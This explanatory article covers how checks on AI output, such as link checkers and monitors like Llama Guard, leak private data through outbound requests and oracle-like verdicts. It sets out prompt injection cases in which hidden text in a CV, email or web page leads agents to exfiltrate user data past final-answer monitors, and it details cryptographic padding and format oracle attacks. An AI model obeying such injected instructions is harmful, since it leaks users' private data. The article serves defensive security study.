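# How Checking an AI System's Output Can Leak Data

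## What a check does, and the two ways it can leak

Companies that deploy AI systems usually test at least some of their output. Software may scan a chatbot's answer for abuse, confirm that its links work or run any code in it, and sometimes a person reads the answer before it goes out. A check is any such test, automatic or human, that comes before someone trusts, shows or uses an AI output. Checks are meant to catch mistakes and attacks, but they can also leak private data, either through something the check does while testing or through the result it reports.

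Suppose a user asks an AI assistant that can read their email to summarize the week's messages, and the assistant's answer contains a link. A safety tool opens the link to check whether the page is safe. To do this, the tool has to send the web server the full address, which can hold a good deal of text after the site's name. If the assistant has copied a line from a private email into that part of the address, the tool delivers the line to whoever runs the server. Even if the tool then classifies the page as dangerous and removes the link before the user sees it, the server's operator already has the line.

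OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the same mechanics for an assistant that opens links itself. OpenAI limits the risk by automatically loading only addresses that already appear on the public web. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so a site's owner can get the data by reading the log. Software can also send the request in the background, without a click from the user, when it loads an image or prepares a preview. The server receives the same address whether the assistant or a safety tool sends it.

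Several companies offer link checks that work this way. Guardrails AI's *Endpoint Is Reachable* (2024), a component that developers can add to an application, sends a request to any address a model writes and checks that the server returns the standard code for success. Protect AI's *URL Reachability Scanner* does much the same for every link in a model's answer. The software company WSO2 offers a quick check that only looks up the site's name and a thorough one that also sends a web request. It recommends the thorough one for live systems. Protect AI's reason for the check is reasonable: language models sometimes invent addresses or give ones that no longer work. Neither Guardrails AI nor Protect AI reports that its tool has leaked anything.

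### Agents and prompt injection

An assistant might copy private mail into a web address because of how it processes text. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A language-model agent is a large language model with tools, such as a mailbox, a search engine or a browser. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model writes a structured request for a tool and pauses while the surrounding software carries it out. The result comes back as more text, and the model generates its next step from there. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the tool results so far all sit together in one stretch of text, which engineers call the context window.

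Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, hoping the system will act on them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction. In an example from OpenAI, an email misleads an assistant into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the sender.

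David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which people typed commands into the form fields of websites. Developers can remove the cause of that attack by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data, never as a command. David C argues that language models have no such boundary, because they only process a sequence of tokens and predict the next one. Researchers can train models to prioritize genuine instructions, or mark outside text as outside text, which makes attacks harder. David C still thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to limit the damage it can do. Attackers are using prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at human readers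 and AI assistants at once.

Anyone who builds a check therefore has to assume that an attacker may have influenced the output being checked, including any address, file name or code in it.

### Monitors, verdicts and side effects

A monitor is a program or model that checks another AI system's outputs or actions. Some monitors are language models. For example, Meta's Llama Guard takes a user's prompt and, optionally, the assistant's reply, and generates either "safe" or "unsafe". If the result is "unsafe", it adds codes for the kinds of hazard it found. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes the 14 possible kinds. Other monitors are short conventional programs, like the link checks above.

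A check reports a verdict, which can be a single word, such as "safe", or something more detailed. Protect AI's scanner returns valid or invalid with a risk score. Guardrails AI's component can produce an error message that names the failed address and, if the server responded, includes the response code. Developers like detailed verdicts because they make faults easier to find, but an outsider who can read them may also learn more.

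A side effect is anything a check does, beyond returning its verdict, that changes or contacts the world outside it. Protect AI's reachability scanner has one because it contacts the site it is checking. The same library's *Malicious URLs Scanner* instead gives the address to a trained model, which scores the chance that it leads to malware from 0 to 1, and compares the score with a threshold. The documentation describes no request to the address itself. However, the text of an address doesn't show whether the page still exists. A developer who needs to know that has a reason to accept the side effect, which is partly why such checks are common.

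### Outbound channels

An outbound channel is an action of the check, such as a web request, that carries data to someone outside. A secret can leak this way when the check acts on an output containing it and that action crosses the system's boundary, even if the check can't detect the secret. The attacker must be able to observe where the data arrives, typically a server they run or a log they can read, but doesn't need to see the verdict.

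A check can leak data even without an attacker, as happens with ordinary email. Many mailing-list messages include, in a part meant for mail software, a web address for removing the recipient from the list. In a January 2017 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, Levine observed that anti-spam software often fetches all such addresses automatically. The sender cannot automatically tell the filter's request from a person's. People could therefore lose subscriptions they wanted to keep, so senders added a page where the reader had to confirm the removal. The filter was only inspecting the message, but the sender's server received its request as an instruction about a particular subscriber. The sender could see that request without learning whether the filter had classed the message as spam.

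Opening links to test them is still a mainstream practice. According to Microsoft's documentation, Safe Links, the company's link scanner for business customers, "detonates" in the background any address without an established reputation. Detonating a link means opening it in isolation and watching what it does.

### Oracles

An oracle is a system that reveals information about a secret through its verdicts or its timing, usually without its builder intending it. The attacker knows what they submitted, sees how the check responded, and infers what the secret must be like to produce that response, so the secret itself never has to be sent to them. The test is whether changing only the secret, while everything the attacker supplies stays the same, can change the verdict or the time the check takes. If it can, the check is an oracle for anyone who can see the difference.

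MITRE's *CWE-204*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes an everyday case, a login page that shows "unknown username" after some failed attempts and "incorrect password" after others. The second message confirms that the account exists, so a stranger can find out who has an account by trying names. Showing the same message for both failures fixes this. MITRE notes that the difference may be a bug or a deliberate choice. Someone might choose it because the specific message helps an honest user who has mistyped a name.

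MITRE lists a real case in which an operating system refused direct remote logins but showed a different message when the password was correct. The system blocked every login it was supposed to block, but an attacker could still tell from the message whether a guessed password was right. The attacker only needed to see the replies on their own screen and be able to keep guessing, because a single reply of this sort usually reveals very little.

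A monitor's verdict can also reveal information about a secret that the monitor has no access to, if the output it judges depends on that secret. In *Block Means Yes*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Suto argues this about the guards that developers place on AI agents.

Outbound channels and oracles need different fixes. Blocking a check's network access can keep it from sending data to an attacker's server, but the attacker may still be able to read an oracle's answers through normal use of the product. Hiding those answers doesn't help if the check has already sent the data out. A tool that sends requests and also returns detailed error messages needs to be examined for both kinds of leak.

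### Missed attacks, and agents that leak without a check

A check can also fail by missing an attack, which is what people usually have in mind when they doubt a safety filter. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Lan and colleagues found that checks on an agent's final answer missed 95 percent of the successful attacks in their experiment, because the agent had already sent the data out and then gave the user a harmless-looking answer. A better detector would help in such cases, because the verdict is wrong. In the opening example, the safety tool may correctly identify the attacker's site every time, but greater accuracy will not keep the email private as long as the tool opens the link to check it.

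Agents can leak data with no check involved, and most of the public attention has gone to these cases. Lan and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page whose title, description or text contained hidden instructions. The agent sent out sensitive data in about 89 percent of 480 runs. They used a small open model and placed the sensitive data directly in its context window, so the result shows that the attack can work but is weak evidence of how often current commercial products fail. Commercial products have had such flaws too. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato AI Labs disclosed three of them on December 3, all since patched and with no customers known to be affected. In June, according to The Next Web, researchers at Varonis had disclosed another set in the same assistant's search feature, which could have exposed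 emails, calendar entries and files after one click. These disclosures concern the assistant itself, not a tool that checks its output.

An operator worried about such leaks might remove the agent's web access. But if a link checker with web access then reads the agent's answers, data can leak through the checker, where the operator may not think to look. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them on their behalf. David C applies the term to language models. It fits a link checker equally well, and the checker may be a simple program with no AI in it.

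### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. In the threat model for leaks through checks, the attacker can influence the AI system's output and see some consequence of the check, but cannot control the checker.

The influence may come from outside, as in Lan and colleagues' study, where the attacker publishes web pages and waits for an agent to read one. This attacker does not need to know the agent's instructions or the model's internals, and cannot alter the agent's code, intercept the user's encrypted traffic or insert messages into the conversation. The attacker may also be the system's own user, such as a customer talking to a company's chatbot that has access to records the customer has no right to see. A user usually sees verdicts directly, as refusals or error messages, and is therefore well placed to exploit an oracle. Someone who has planted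 text on a web page normally sees no verdicts but can easily run a server, which is all that an outbound channel requires.

An attacker who does not control the checker cannot change its code or settings, or read its memory or private logs. They can only supply material, which the checker processes as designed. Someone who has already broken into the checker can read what it reads and does not need either kind of leak.

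The consequence that the attacker sees can be slight, such as a request arriving at a server, a refusal or an unusually slow reply. An attacker who sees no consequence learns nothing by these routes, though a side effect may still do harm, as with the lost subscriptions. The secret is anything that the AI system or the checker can access but the attacker is not entitled to, such as a mailbox, a password or a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot.

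## How validity checks gave away secrets in cryptography

Cryptographers have dealt with leaks of this kind since at least 1998. The threat model is much the same, but the attacker sends altered messages to a program that decrypts them. The program checks each decrypted message because a damaged one is useless and may be dangerous. Researchers found that in several widely used systems, they could reconstruct the secret message from the results of these checks.

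### Encryption, padding and authentication codes

Encryption uses a key to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext). In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. In public-key encryption (RSA is the best-known example), anyone can encrypt with the receiver's public key, but only the receiver's private key can decrypt. Public-key encryption is slow, so most systems use it only to send a short symmetric key and then encrypt the message with that key.

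Many symmetric ciphers work on blocks of a fixed size, such as 8 bytes in older ciphers and 16 in AES, the current standard. Few messages fill a whole number of blocks, so the sender adds filler, called padding, which the receiver removes after decrypting. In one common scheme, five bytes of padding consist of the number 5 written five times. The receiver reads the last byte, counts back that many places and checks that each holds the same number. RSA messages carry padding too, mostly random bytes in a set pattern. If the pattern is wrong, programmers naturally have the software report an error.

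Encryption hides a message but doesn't by itself stop anyone from altering it. With many older methods, an attacker who changes a bit of the ciphertext changes a predictable bit of the plaintext, even without knowing the plaintext. Cryptographers call such encryption malleable. A message authentication code, or MAC, lets the receiver detect alteration. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver recomputes it and rejects the message if the tags differ. Someone without the key has practically no chance of producing the right tag for an altered message.

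In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker creates ciphertexts, submits them, and learns something about how each one decrypts. Textbook versions assumed that the attacker received the complete decryption each time, so many people considered these attacks a theoretical worry.

### A million questions to a web server

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that learning one bit per attempt was enough to decrypt a message. Under version 1.5 of that standard, a correctly padded block starts with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte, and the data. Web browsers used this format to send a fresh secret to a server in SSL 3.0, the protocol that then protected web connections. The server decrypted the block, and if the format was wrong, it sent an alert and closed the connection.

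RSA is malleable, meaning that anyone with the public key can turn an encryption of an unknown number *m* into an encryption of *m* times *s*, for any *s* they like. When the server decrypts the result, it gets the remainder after dividing this product by a public number *n*. If the server accepts it, the attacker knows that the remainder starts with the bytes 0 and 2, which places it in a narrow range. The attacker also knows *s*, so *m* can lie only in certain intervals. Further acceptances rule out more possibilities until only one number is left.

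Most attempts fail. For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher estimated the chance that an arbitrary value has the right format at about 0.18 in 65,536, or one in 364,000. His estimate allows for three successes, which take about 1.09 million attempts. After that, the attacker can choose much better values of *s* and halve the remaining range about once every 11 attempts, which adds only about 11,000 attempts. The total is roughly 2<sup>20</sup>, or a little over a million. When Bleichenbacher tested the attack on a purpose-built oracle, not a commercial server, it took between 300,000 and 2 million attempts with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys.

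SSL had strong authentication, but it came too late to stop the attack. At the end of the opening exchange, the browser had to send a message that only someone who knew the secret could compute. The attacker couldn't compute it but didn't need to, because the server had already accepted or rejected the padding. Hal Finney examined three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher and found that one checked only the padding format. Another checked more but sent different alerts for different faults, so it was still open to the attack. Only the third checked everything and revealed nothing through its alerts.

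Bleichenbacher also foresaw that an attacker could use timing instead of an error message. Suppose a server checks the padding first and verifies a digital signature only if the padding is right. An attacker can't forge the signature, so the server rejects every attempt, but it takes longer to reject those with good padding. Bleichenbacher advised designers to check a message's integrity immediately after decrypting it, or preferably before, and recommended the new padding in version 2 of the standard. Three years later, James Manger attacked implementations of version 2 in a similar way.

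### Padding errors, one byte at a time

In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, Vaudenay (2002) applied the idea to symmetric encryption. Cipher-block chaining (CBC) was a very common way of encrypting messages longer than one block. To decrypt a block, the receiver runs the cipher backwards and combines the result with the previous ciphertext block by exclusive-or, which flips each bit of the result wherever the previous ciphertext block has a 1. An attacker who changes a byte in the previous ciphertext block therefore changes the byte at the same position in the decrypted block, and knows which bits have flipped.

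The attacker sends the receiver two blocks, keeps the second one fixed, and varies the last byte of the first until the padding error disappears. The decrypted block then most likely ends in a 1, which is valid padding of length one. The attacker can work out the original byte from the change that produced the 1. They then aim for padding of length two to get the next byte, and continue leftwards through the block.

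The padding error lets the attacker confirm each byte separately. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding one takes at most 256 tries, and about 128 on average. The tries for each byte add up, so a 16-byte block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries, and about 2,048 on average. Vaudenay's own example uses 8-byte blocks, which take 1,024 tries on average. If the attacker could only test guesses for a whole 16-byte block, the possibilities for each byte would multiply to 256<sup>16</sup>, a number with 39 digits.

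How well the attack worked in practice depended on what a protocol did after an error. In TLS 1.0, the successor to SSL, a padding error ended the session and its key, so the attacker could make only one wrong guess per connection and had a 1 in 256 chance of confirming the last byte of a block with a random guess. WTLS, a version of TLS for mobile phones, sent its padding warnings unencrypted and usually kept the session going, which was close to ideal for the attacker. Receivers using IPsec, which protects internet traffic at a lower level, discarded bad messages and only noted them in a log. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still get one bit of information from the lack of a response, or from the auditor's reaction to the log.

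TLS 1.0 also used a MAC, but the sender computed it before adding the padding, so the receiver had to process the padding before verifying the MAC. Vaudenay examined several other ways of chaining blocks, including encrypting everything two or three times with CBC, and found versions of the attack for them. One proposal with a security proof did worse than plain CBC because the attack revealed part of the key. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the attacker never learned whether the padding was valid.

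### The quick check in OpenPGP

The padding check was arguably necessary, since the receiver has to remove the padding somehow. OpenPGP, a standard format for encrypted email and files, had a check that was there only for convenience. OpenPGP messages began with a block of random bytes, followed by a repeat of its last two. The receiving program decrypted this short opening and compared the two pairs. If they differed, the key was probably wrong and the program could stop before decrypting the rest. According to the CERT Coordination Center (2005) in *OpenPGP vulnerable to chosen-ciphertext attacks in cipher feedback (CFB) mode*, the check was meant to save time on futile decryption attempts.

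Mister and Zuccherato (2006), in *An Attack on CFB Mode Encryption as Used by OpenPGP*, showed that this "quick check" could reveal 16 bits of any block of a message. In the mode that OpenPGP used, the program encrypts the previous ciphertext block and combines the result with the next plaintext block by exclusive-or, so the encrypted block serves as a mask. The quick check involves two pairs of mask bytes. One pair, *F*, is the same for every message under the same key, and the other, *X*, depends on a ciphertext block that the attacker can choose. If *U* and *V* are the ciphertext bytes at the two places that the program compares, the check passes exactly when

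*U* ⊕ *F* = *V* ⊕ *X*,

where ⊕ stands for exclusive-or. The attacker knows *U* and *V*, having sent them. A passed check therefore gives the attacker *F* if they know *X*, and *X* if they know *F*.

The attacker first needs to know the first two bytes of some plaintext block, which reveal *X* for that block. These bytes are often easy to guess, because popular OpenPGP programs compressed messages by default and compressed data starts with a standard header. The attacker then tries values of *V* until the check passes. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so this takes about 32,768 queries on average. It yields *F*, which stays valid for the whole message. For any other block, about 32,768 more queries give *X*, which reveals the first two bytes of that block's plaintext. Reading two bytes from each of ten more blocks would therefore take about 360,000 queries, including the set-up. This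 is much slower than Vaudenay's attack, because the check only confirms both bytes together, so the attacker can't guess them one at a time.

Mister and Zuccherato tried the attack on GnuPG, a popular free OpenPGP program, which displayed a "bad key" error whenever the quick check failed. An ordinary computer with a 1.8 GHz processor went through all 65,536 values in under two hours. Recovering the first two bytes of a chosen block therefore took less than four hours, including the set-up, and each further block took another two. The attacker can prepare all the queries in advance and send them in parallel, since none depends on an earlier answer.

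The attack was limited because it recovered only two bytes per block, which is a quarter of an 8-byte block or an eighth of a 16-byte one. If the sender had compressed the message, it was unclear whether those fragments would reveal anything readable. A person would also notice a problem long before receiving thirty thousand messages that failed to decrypt. Mister and Zuccherato considered the attack unlikely against human users and more plausible against servers that process encrypted requests automatically. The attack could work even if the server sent no error message. The server stops early when the check fails, so an attacker can make the encrypted message very long and tell from a slow reply that the check passed.

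OpenPGP's designers were already adding a stronger integrity test that used a hash of the whole message, a short fingerprint that changes if the message does. The hash would detect the attacker's alterations, but only after the program had run the quick check and decrypted everything. Mister and Zuccherato expected the hash to make timing attacks easier, because a message that passed the quick check would now take even longer to process. They proposed keeping the repeated bytes in the format, so that old software would still work, but having programs ignore them. If users still wanted a fast test for a wrong key, the sender could include a hash of the key. Several vendors switched off the quick check for messages encrypted with a public key. *Legacy Encryption Downgrade Attacks against LibrePGP and CMS* (Strenzke and Roth, 2025) reports that GnuPG no longer enforces the quick check, but that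 a recent version of RNP, another OpenPGP library, still did.

### When the parser is the oracle

XML is a text format that many business systems use to exchange data, and XML Encryption is the standard for encrypting parts of an XML document. It uses CBC, but Vaudenay's attack doesn't work on its padding because only the last byte has a fixed meaning and the others can be anything. In *How to Break XML Encryption*, Jager and Somorovsky (2011) found an oracle in the next step, when the server parses the decrypted text back into a document.

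Of the 128 ASCII characters, 31 can make an XML parser reject a text. Most are invisible control characters, and the other two are the ampersand and the opening angle bracket, which cause errors when they appear out of place. Jager and Somorovsky tested Apache Axis2, a popular framework for web services, which returned the same security error whether the decrypted text contained one of these characters or had bad padding. Using one error for both problems didn't protect the message, because the attacker could still tell the error from a normal reply and arrange the ciphertext so that it didn't matter which problem had caused the error.

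Jager and Somorovsky's attack needed about 14 requests per byte on average, compared with 128 for a related attack on a padding oracle. A padding check typically confirms one value in 256, whereas nearly a quarter of the ASCII characters cause a parsing error, so each response rules out more possibilities. With the attacking program and the server on the same machine, they recovered 160 bytes in 2,137 requests and under 10 seconds, and 16,000 bytes in about 17 minutes. They reported the problem to Apache, Red Hat, IBM and Microsoft, among others, and all of them acknowledged it.

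Digital signatures did not stop the attack, even though altering a signed ciphertext invalidates the signature. The server decided separately which parts of a document to decrypt and which parts the signature covered, so Jager and Somorovsky could place a copy of the encrypted data in an unsigned part of the message and the server would decrypt it. All the example configurations they examined for Axis2's security module, and all the standard examples for Red Hat's JBoss, had this weakness.

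In *Format Oracles on OpenPGP*, Maury, Reinhard and colleagues (2015) use the term "format oracle" for any system that reveals whether decrypted data fits an expected format. They trace the problem to the misconception that encrypting data that has a recognisable structure provides a weak integrity check. Three OpenPGP programs and libraries, including GnuPG, produced error messages about problems such as an unknown compression method, and these sometimes included the offending decrypted byte. With the best of these oracles, an attacker could recover a byte in as few as two requests. The leak would occur only if another application passed the messages to an outsider. Maury and colleagues thought this was a realistic danger because most programmers who use a cryptographic library are not cryptographers and may assume its error messages are harmless.

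### EFAIL and the mail programs that sent plaintext out

The attacks so far all rely on oracles. *Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2018) describes an attack in which the plaintext leaves through an outbound channel instead. The attacker has obtained an encrypted email, perhaps years ago, and sends an altered version of it to someone who can decrypt it. The victim's mail program decrypts the message and, to display it as a web page, requests an image from the attacker's server, with the decrypted text in the image's address. This is nearly the same leak as in the link checker example.

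According to the EFAIL website, the researchers found such channels in 25 of the 35 mail programs they tested with S/MIME, the encryption standard common in companies, and in 10 of the 28 they tested with OpenPGP. In their tests, a single altered S/MIME email could leak up to 500 encrypted messages.

Some of the attacks exploited the malleability of the encryption to insert an image reference into the encrypted text. Others were simpler and didn't require the attacker to alter the encrypted text. They worked against Apple Mail, the iPhone's mail program and Mozilla Thunderbird. These programs joined the decrypted text to unencrypted parts that the attacker had written and treated the whole as a single page.

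Several programs used OpenPGP's integrity hash to detect the alterations, but they only warned the user and still displayed the message, including its images. Signatures didn't help either, because mail programs showed messages even when the signature was invalid. The attack on OpenPGP worked only about one time in three, mostly because compression made it harder to guess the plaintext the attacker needed to know.

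In the short term, the researchers recommended decrypting messages in a separate application that could not load anything from the web, or turning off the display of web-formatted email. Mail companies released patches, but other people soon published ways around the patches for Thunderbird and Apple Mail. As a longer-term fix, drafts of the new S/MIME and OpenPGP standards recommended encryption with built-in authentication. The OpenPGP draft also advised programs not to show users a message that had failed its integrity check.

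### Authenticating before decrypting

Moxie Marlinspike gave the best-known short statement of the lesson in *The Cryptographic Doom Principle* (2011), writing that performing any cryptographic operation on a message before verifying its MAC "will somehow inevitably lead to doom". To combine encryption with a MAC, a sender can compute the MAC of the plaintext and attach it unencrypted, encrypt the plaintext and its MAC together, or encrypt first and compute the MAC of the ciphertext. Only the last method satisfies the principle, because it lets the receiver verify the MAC before doing anything else.

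This order removes the oracle. The receiver rejects practically every altered ciphertext before decrypting it, so the plaintext can't affect the reply. Modern "authenticated encryption" modes build the MAC in, so users don't have to choose an order.

Besides Vaudenay's attack, Marlinspike gives the example of SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers. SSH encrypted the length of each message along with the message, so a server had to decrypt the first four bytes to learn how much data to wait for before it could verify the MAC. An attacker could send a captured ciphertext block as the start of a new message, then send one byte at a time and count how many the server read before it gave up. That count was the decrypted value of four secret bytes. The attack worked without a padding check or a telltale error message.

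Receivers can't always authenticate a message before decrypting it. Older standards don't provide for this, and their users still want to read old messages. With a very large file, the receiver may have to read all the data twice, once to verify it and once to decrypt it, which Maury and colleagues note can be impractical. In public-key encryption, the two parties often have no shared secret yet from which to compute a MAC, because the purpose of the exchange is to share one. In these situations, designers have tried to hide the result of the validity check.

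### Hiding the result

The simplest defense is to return the same error for every failure. OpenSSL, the most widely used free software for TLS, did this in December 2001 by treating bad padding like a bad MAC. OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004) explains that encrypting the error codes in transit was not enough, because the server might also write them to a log. An attacker without permission to open the log might still see its size, and entries of different lengths would show which error had occurred. Uniform errors also hinder honest developers, who, as Jager and Somorovsky point out, need informative messages to get their software working with an encrypted service.

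Identical errors can still arrive at different times. Early versions of OpenSSL skipped the MAC computation when the padding was bad, so a padding error came back sooner. In February 2003, Brice Canvel described an attack based on this difference. OpenSSL released a fix the same month that computed a MAC even when the padding was bad, to obtain what the project called "(nearly) uniform timing". Code that fully achieves this goal is usually called constant-time code. It goes through the same steps and accesses the same memory locations whatever the secret is, so that an observer learns nothing about the secret by timing it.

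Silent substitution removes the visible rejection. Under the TLS 1.2 specification of 2008, a server must not send an alert when the padding of an RSA-encrypted secret is wrong. Instead, it uses a random value prepared in advance as the secret and continues. The connection fails a few steps later because the two sides hold different secrets. It would fail at the same point if the attacker sent a correctly padded message without knowing its contents, so the attacker can't tell from the failure whether the padding was correct.

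Implicit rejection is a way to handle an invalid ciphertext without revealing that it is invalid. It is part of ML-KEM, the key-agreement method that the US standards agency NIST published in 2024 to protect against future quantum computers. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext, encrypts the result again, and compares the new ciphertext with the one it received. If they match, the receiver derives the shared key from the decrypted message. If they differ, it computes a random-looking key from the received ciphertext and a stored secret, and reports no error. The same bad ciphertext always produces the same substitute key. If the substitute key were random each time, an attacker who could compare the resulting keys could detect the rejection by sending the same ciphertext twice.

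### Why the repairs kept failing

The small timing difference implied by "nearly" in OpenSSL's note was enough for an attack. Computing a MAC takes slightly longer for a longer message, and the message length left after removing the padding depends on the padding. The TLS 1.2 specification described this difference as too small to exploit. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson published Lucky Thirteen, an attack that exploited it. They recovered plaintext by timing many responses from a nearby server and averaging out random network delays.

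Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, found that Bleichenbacher's attack still affected almost a third of the 100 most popular web domains twenty years after its publication. As a demonstration, they signed a message with the private key of facebook.com. Many of the vulnerable servers revealed the result of the validity check through behaviour that their programmers may not have thought of as an answer, such as an abruptly closed connection, a timeout or a duplicate alert. A year later, Ronen, Gillham and colleagues (2019), in *The 9 Lives of Bleichenbacher's CAT*, tested nine popular TLS implementations and broke seven. They looked for subtler traces, including those that a program leaves in a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that programs on the same machine share.

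The Marvin attack of 2023 needed only measurements of how long RSA decryption took. Kario (2025), the researcher behind it, describes a flaw in how OpenSSL's developers had combined its parts, although the low-level arithmetic was sound. More than 35 other implementations were also vulnerable. SOCShield (2026), an anonymous security blog, reports a similar case from 2026 in Authlib, a Python library for logins. Authlib relied on a lower-level library that correctly returned random bytes when the padding was bad, but Authlib then raised its own error, which again revealed whether the padding was valid. Returning random bytes protects the secret only if every layer above the decryption treats them like a real value.

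Constant-time code is also hard to define. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, finds that the term has different meanings across universities and companies, and that code often protects less than a specification assumes. Brumley used this gap to find a leak in the loading of private keys. The leak came from a fault in the specification, and Brumley confirmed it in both OpenSSL and BoringSSL, Google's version of the same software.

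In ML-KEM and similar methods, the check can leak information through a device's physical behavior. In *Curse of Re-encryption* (2022), Rei Ueno and colleagues measured a device's power consumption or radio emissions while it re-encrypted the decrypted message for the comparison. The measurements showed whether decryption had produced a particular message that the attacker expected. Designers had added this step to protect against chosen-ciphertext attacks, but its leakage gave Ueno and colleagues the oracle they needed for one. They could recover keys from most of the methods that NIST was then considering, including Kyber, on which ML-KEM is based. The attacker has to be close enough to the device to take measurements, so the danger is mainly to smart cards and similar hardware, and much smaller for a server in a guarded building.

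### Old modes that undo new ones

Authenticated encryption can also fail when the same software still supports an older mode. Strenzke and Roth examined LibrePGP, a recent offshoot of OpenPGP that GnuPG uses, and the Cryptographic Message Syntax, on which S/MIME is built. Both formats offer authenticated modes alongside older ones that have no protection against alteration, and both could use the same key for either. An attacker can repackage a message from the new mode as one in the old mode, which the receiving program then decrypts without checking its integrity. If the attacker sees the result, they can use it to attack the original message.

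For ordinary text, this lets the attacker confirm guesses about a block with only a few unknown bytes. When the message is a key encrypted with a method called AES Key Wrap, the attacker can recover it completely. Strenzke and Roth note that other researchers had broken XML Encryption in a similar way in 2013. They found no real application that was vulnerable to their own attacks, and they consider current email programs an unrealistic target. They still argue for acting because oracles have repeatedly turned up where a protocol's design gave no reason to expect them.

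They recommend key separation, in which the software derives a different key for each mode, so that decrypting in the old mode reveals nothing about the new one. The current OpenPGP standard works this way. CMS gained it as an option in January 2025, after Strenzke and Roth reported the problem. The maintainer of GnuPG told them that no such change was planned for LibrePGP. Removing the old modes would be simpler, but people could no longer decrypt data they had stored using those modes, and S/MIME email still uses CBC widely.

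*Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) explains that TLS 1.3 no longer uses RSA encryption to exchange keys, so a server that supports only this version has nothing for Bleichenbacher's attack to exploit. Some servers still accept TLS 1.2 to support older software, and other protocols still use the padding that Bleichenbacher attacked in 1998.

Researchers are still improving the attack. *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (García Escartín, November 2026) describes a variant for an attacker who already knows the last three bytes of the message. If the oracle reveals whether the decrypted block starts with the bytes 0 and 2, each query yields one more bit. Recovering the message in a 2,048-bit RSA block would then take around 2,000 queries, while the original attack needs about a million. If the oracle tests the whole padding format, the attacker needs roughly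 four to six queries per bit. The variant requires more computation on the attacker's own machine, but a standard laptop can handle it. An attacker who doesn't know the last three bytes can find them first with about 65,000 queries or somewhat more. García Escartín tested the method on older versions of a Python encryption package, reports that exploitable oracles still appear from time to time, and advises developers to stop using this padding.

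## How much a verdict can reveal

The attacks on encryption took from two queries per byte to more than a million per message, although many of the checks they exploited reported only pass or fail. Information theory explains much of this difference. It sets a limit on how much an attacker can learn from a given number of verdicts, and that limit is the same whether the verdicts come from a padding check, a content filter or a human reviewer.

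### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. The customer has wrong results as evidence if the program does its job badly, but usually has no evidence if it leaks the data.

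The program could leak the data in an obvious way, such as by writing it to a file that the owner can read. Less obviously, it could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see, or vary how heavily it uses the computer, which another program on the same machine can detect. Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and the computer's workload as a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication. By this classification, a check's verdict is a legitimate channel and its running time is a covert one. Whoever writes a check is usually honest, unlike the owner in Lampson's example, but an attacker who shapes the check's input can use the same channels.

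Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. The customer could instead control what goes into each channel, for example by working out the bill in advance from published prices. For covert channels, this may mean deliberately slowing the program. Lampson's more efficient alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

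### Noninterference and declassification

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, the standard definition of no leakage at all. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can affect what is later visible to the second. If a check is noninterfering, changing only the secret changes nothing the attacker can observe, so the check can't be an oracle.

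A password check can't meet the standard of noninterference. If someone types "tulip", the reply depends on whether the password is "tulip", and the check would be useless if it didn't. Even a failed login reveals that the password isn't "tulip". Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that noninterference rules out password checkers altogether. It also rules out a program that publishes the average of a set of confidential salaries.

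Such systems need declassification, a deliberate, limited release of information that depends on a secret. Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system the release happens, and when. A policy that covers only one of these can fail. In their example, a shop may record up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number.

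### Counting the outcomes

The amount that a check releases depends first on how many different outcomes the attacker can tell apart. One bit is the information in an answer that halves the possibilities, so a secret with *M* equally likely values holds log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits. Suppose a check has *k* distinguishable outcomes. For any given input from the attacker, each possible secret leads to one outcome, so the outcomes sort the secrets into at most *k* groups. The attacker learns which group the secret is in and nothing more. If group *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the average information gained is

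*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*.

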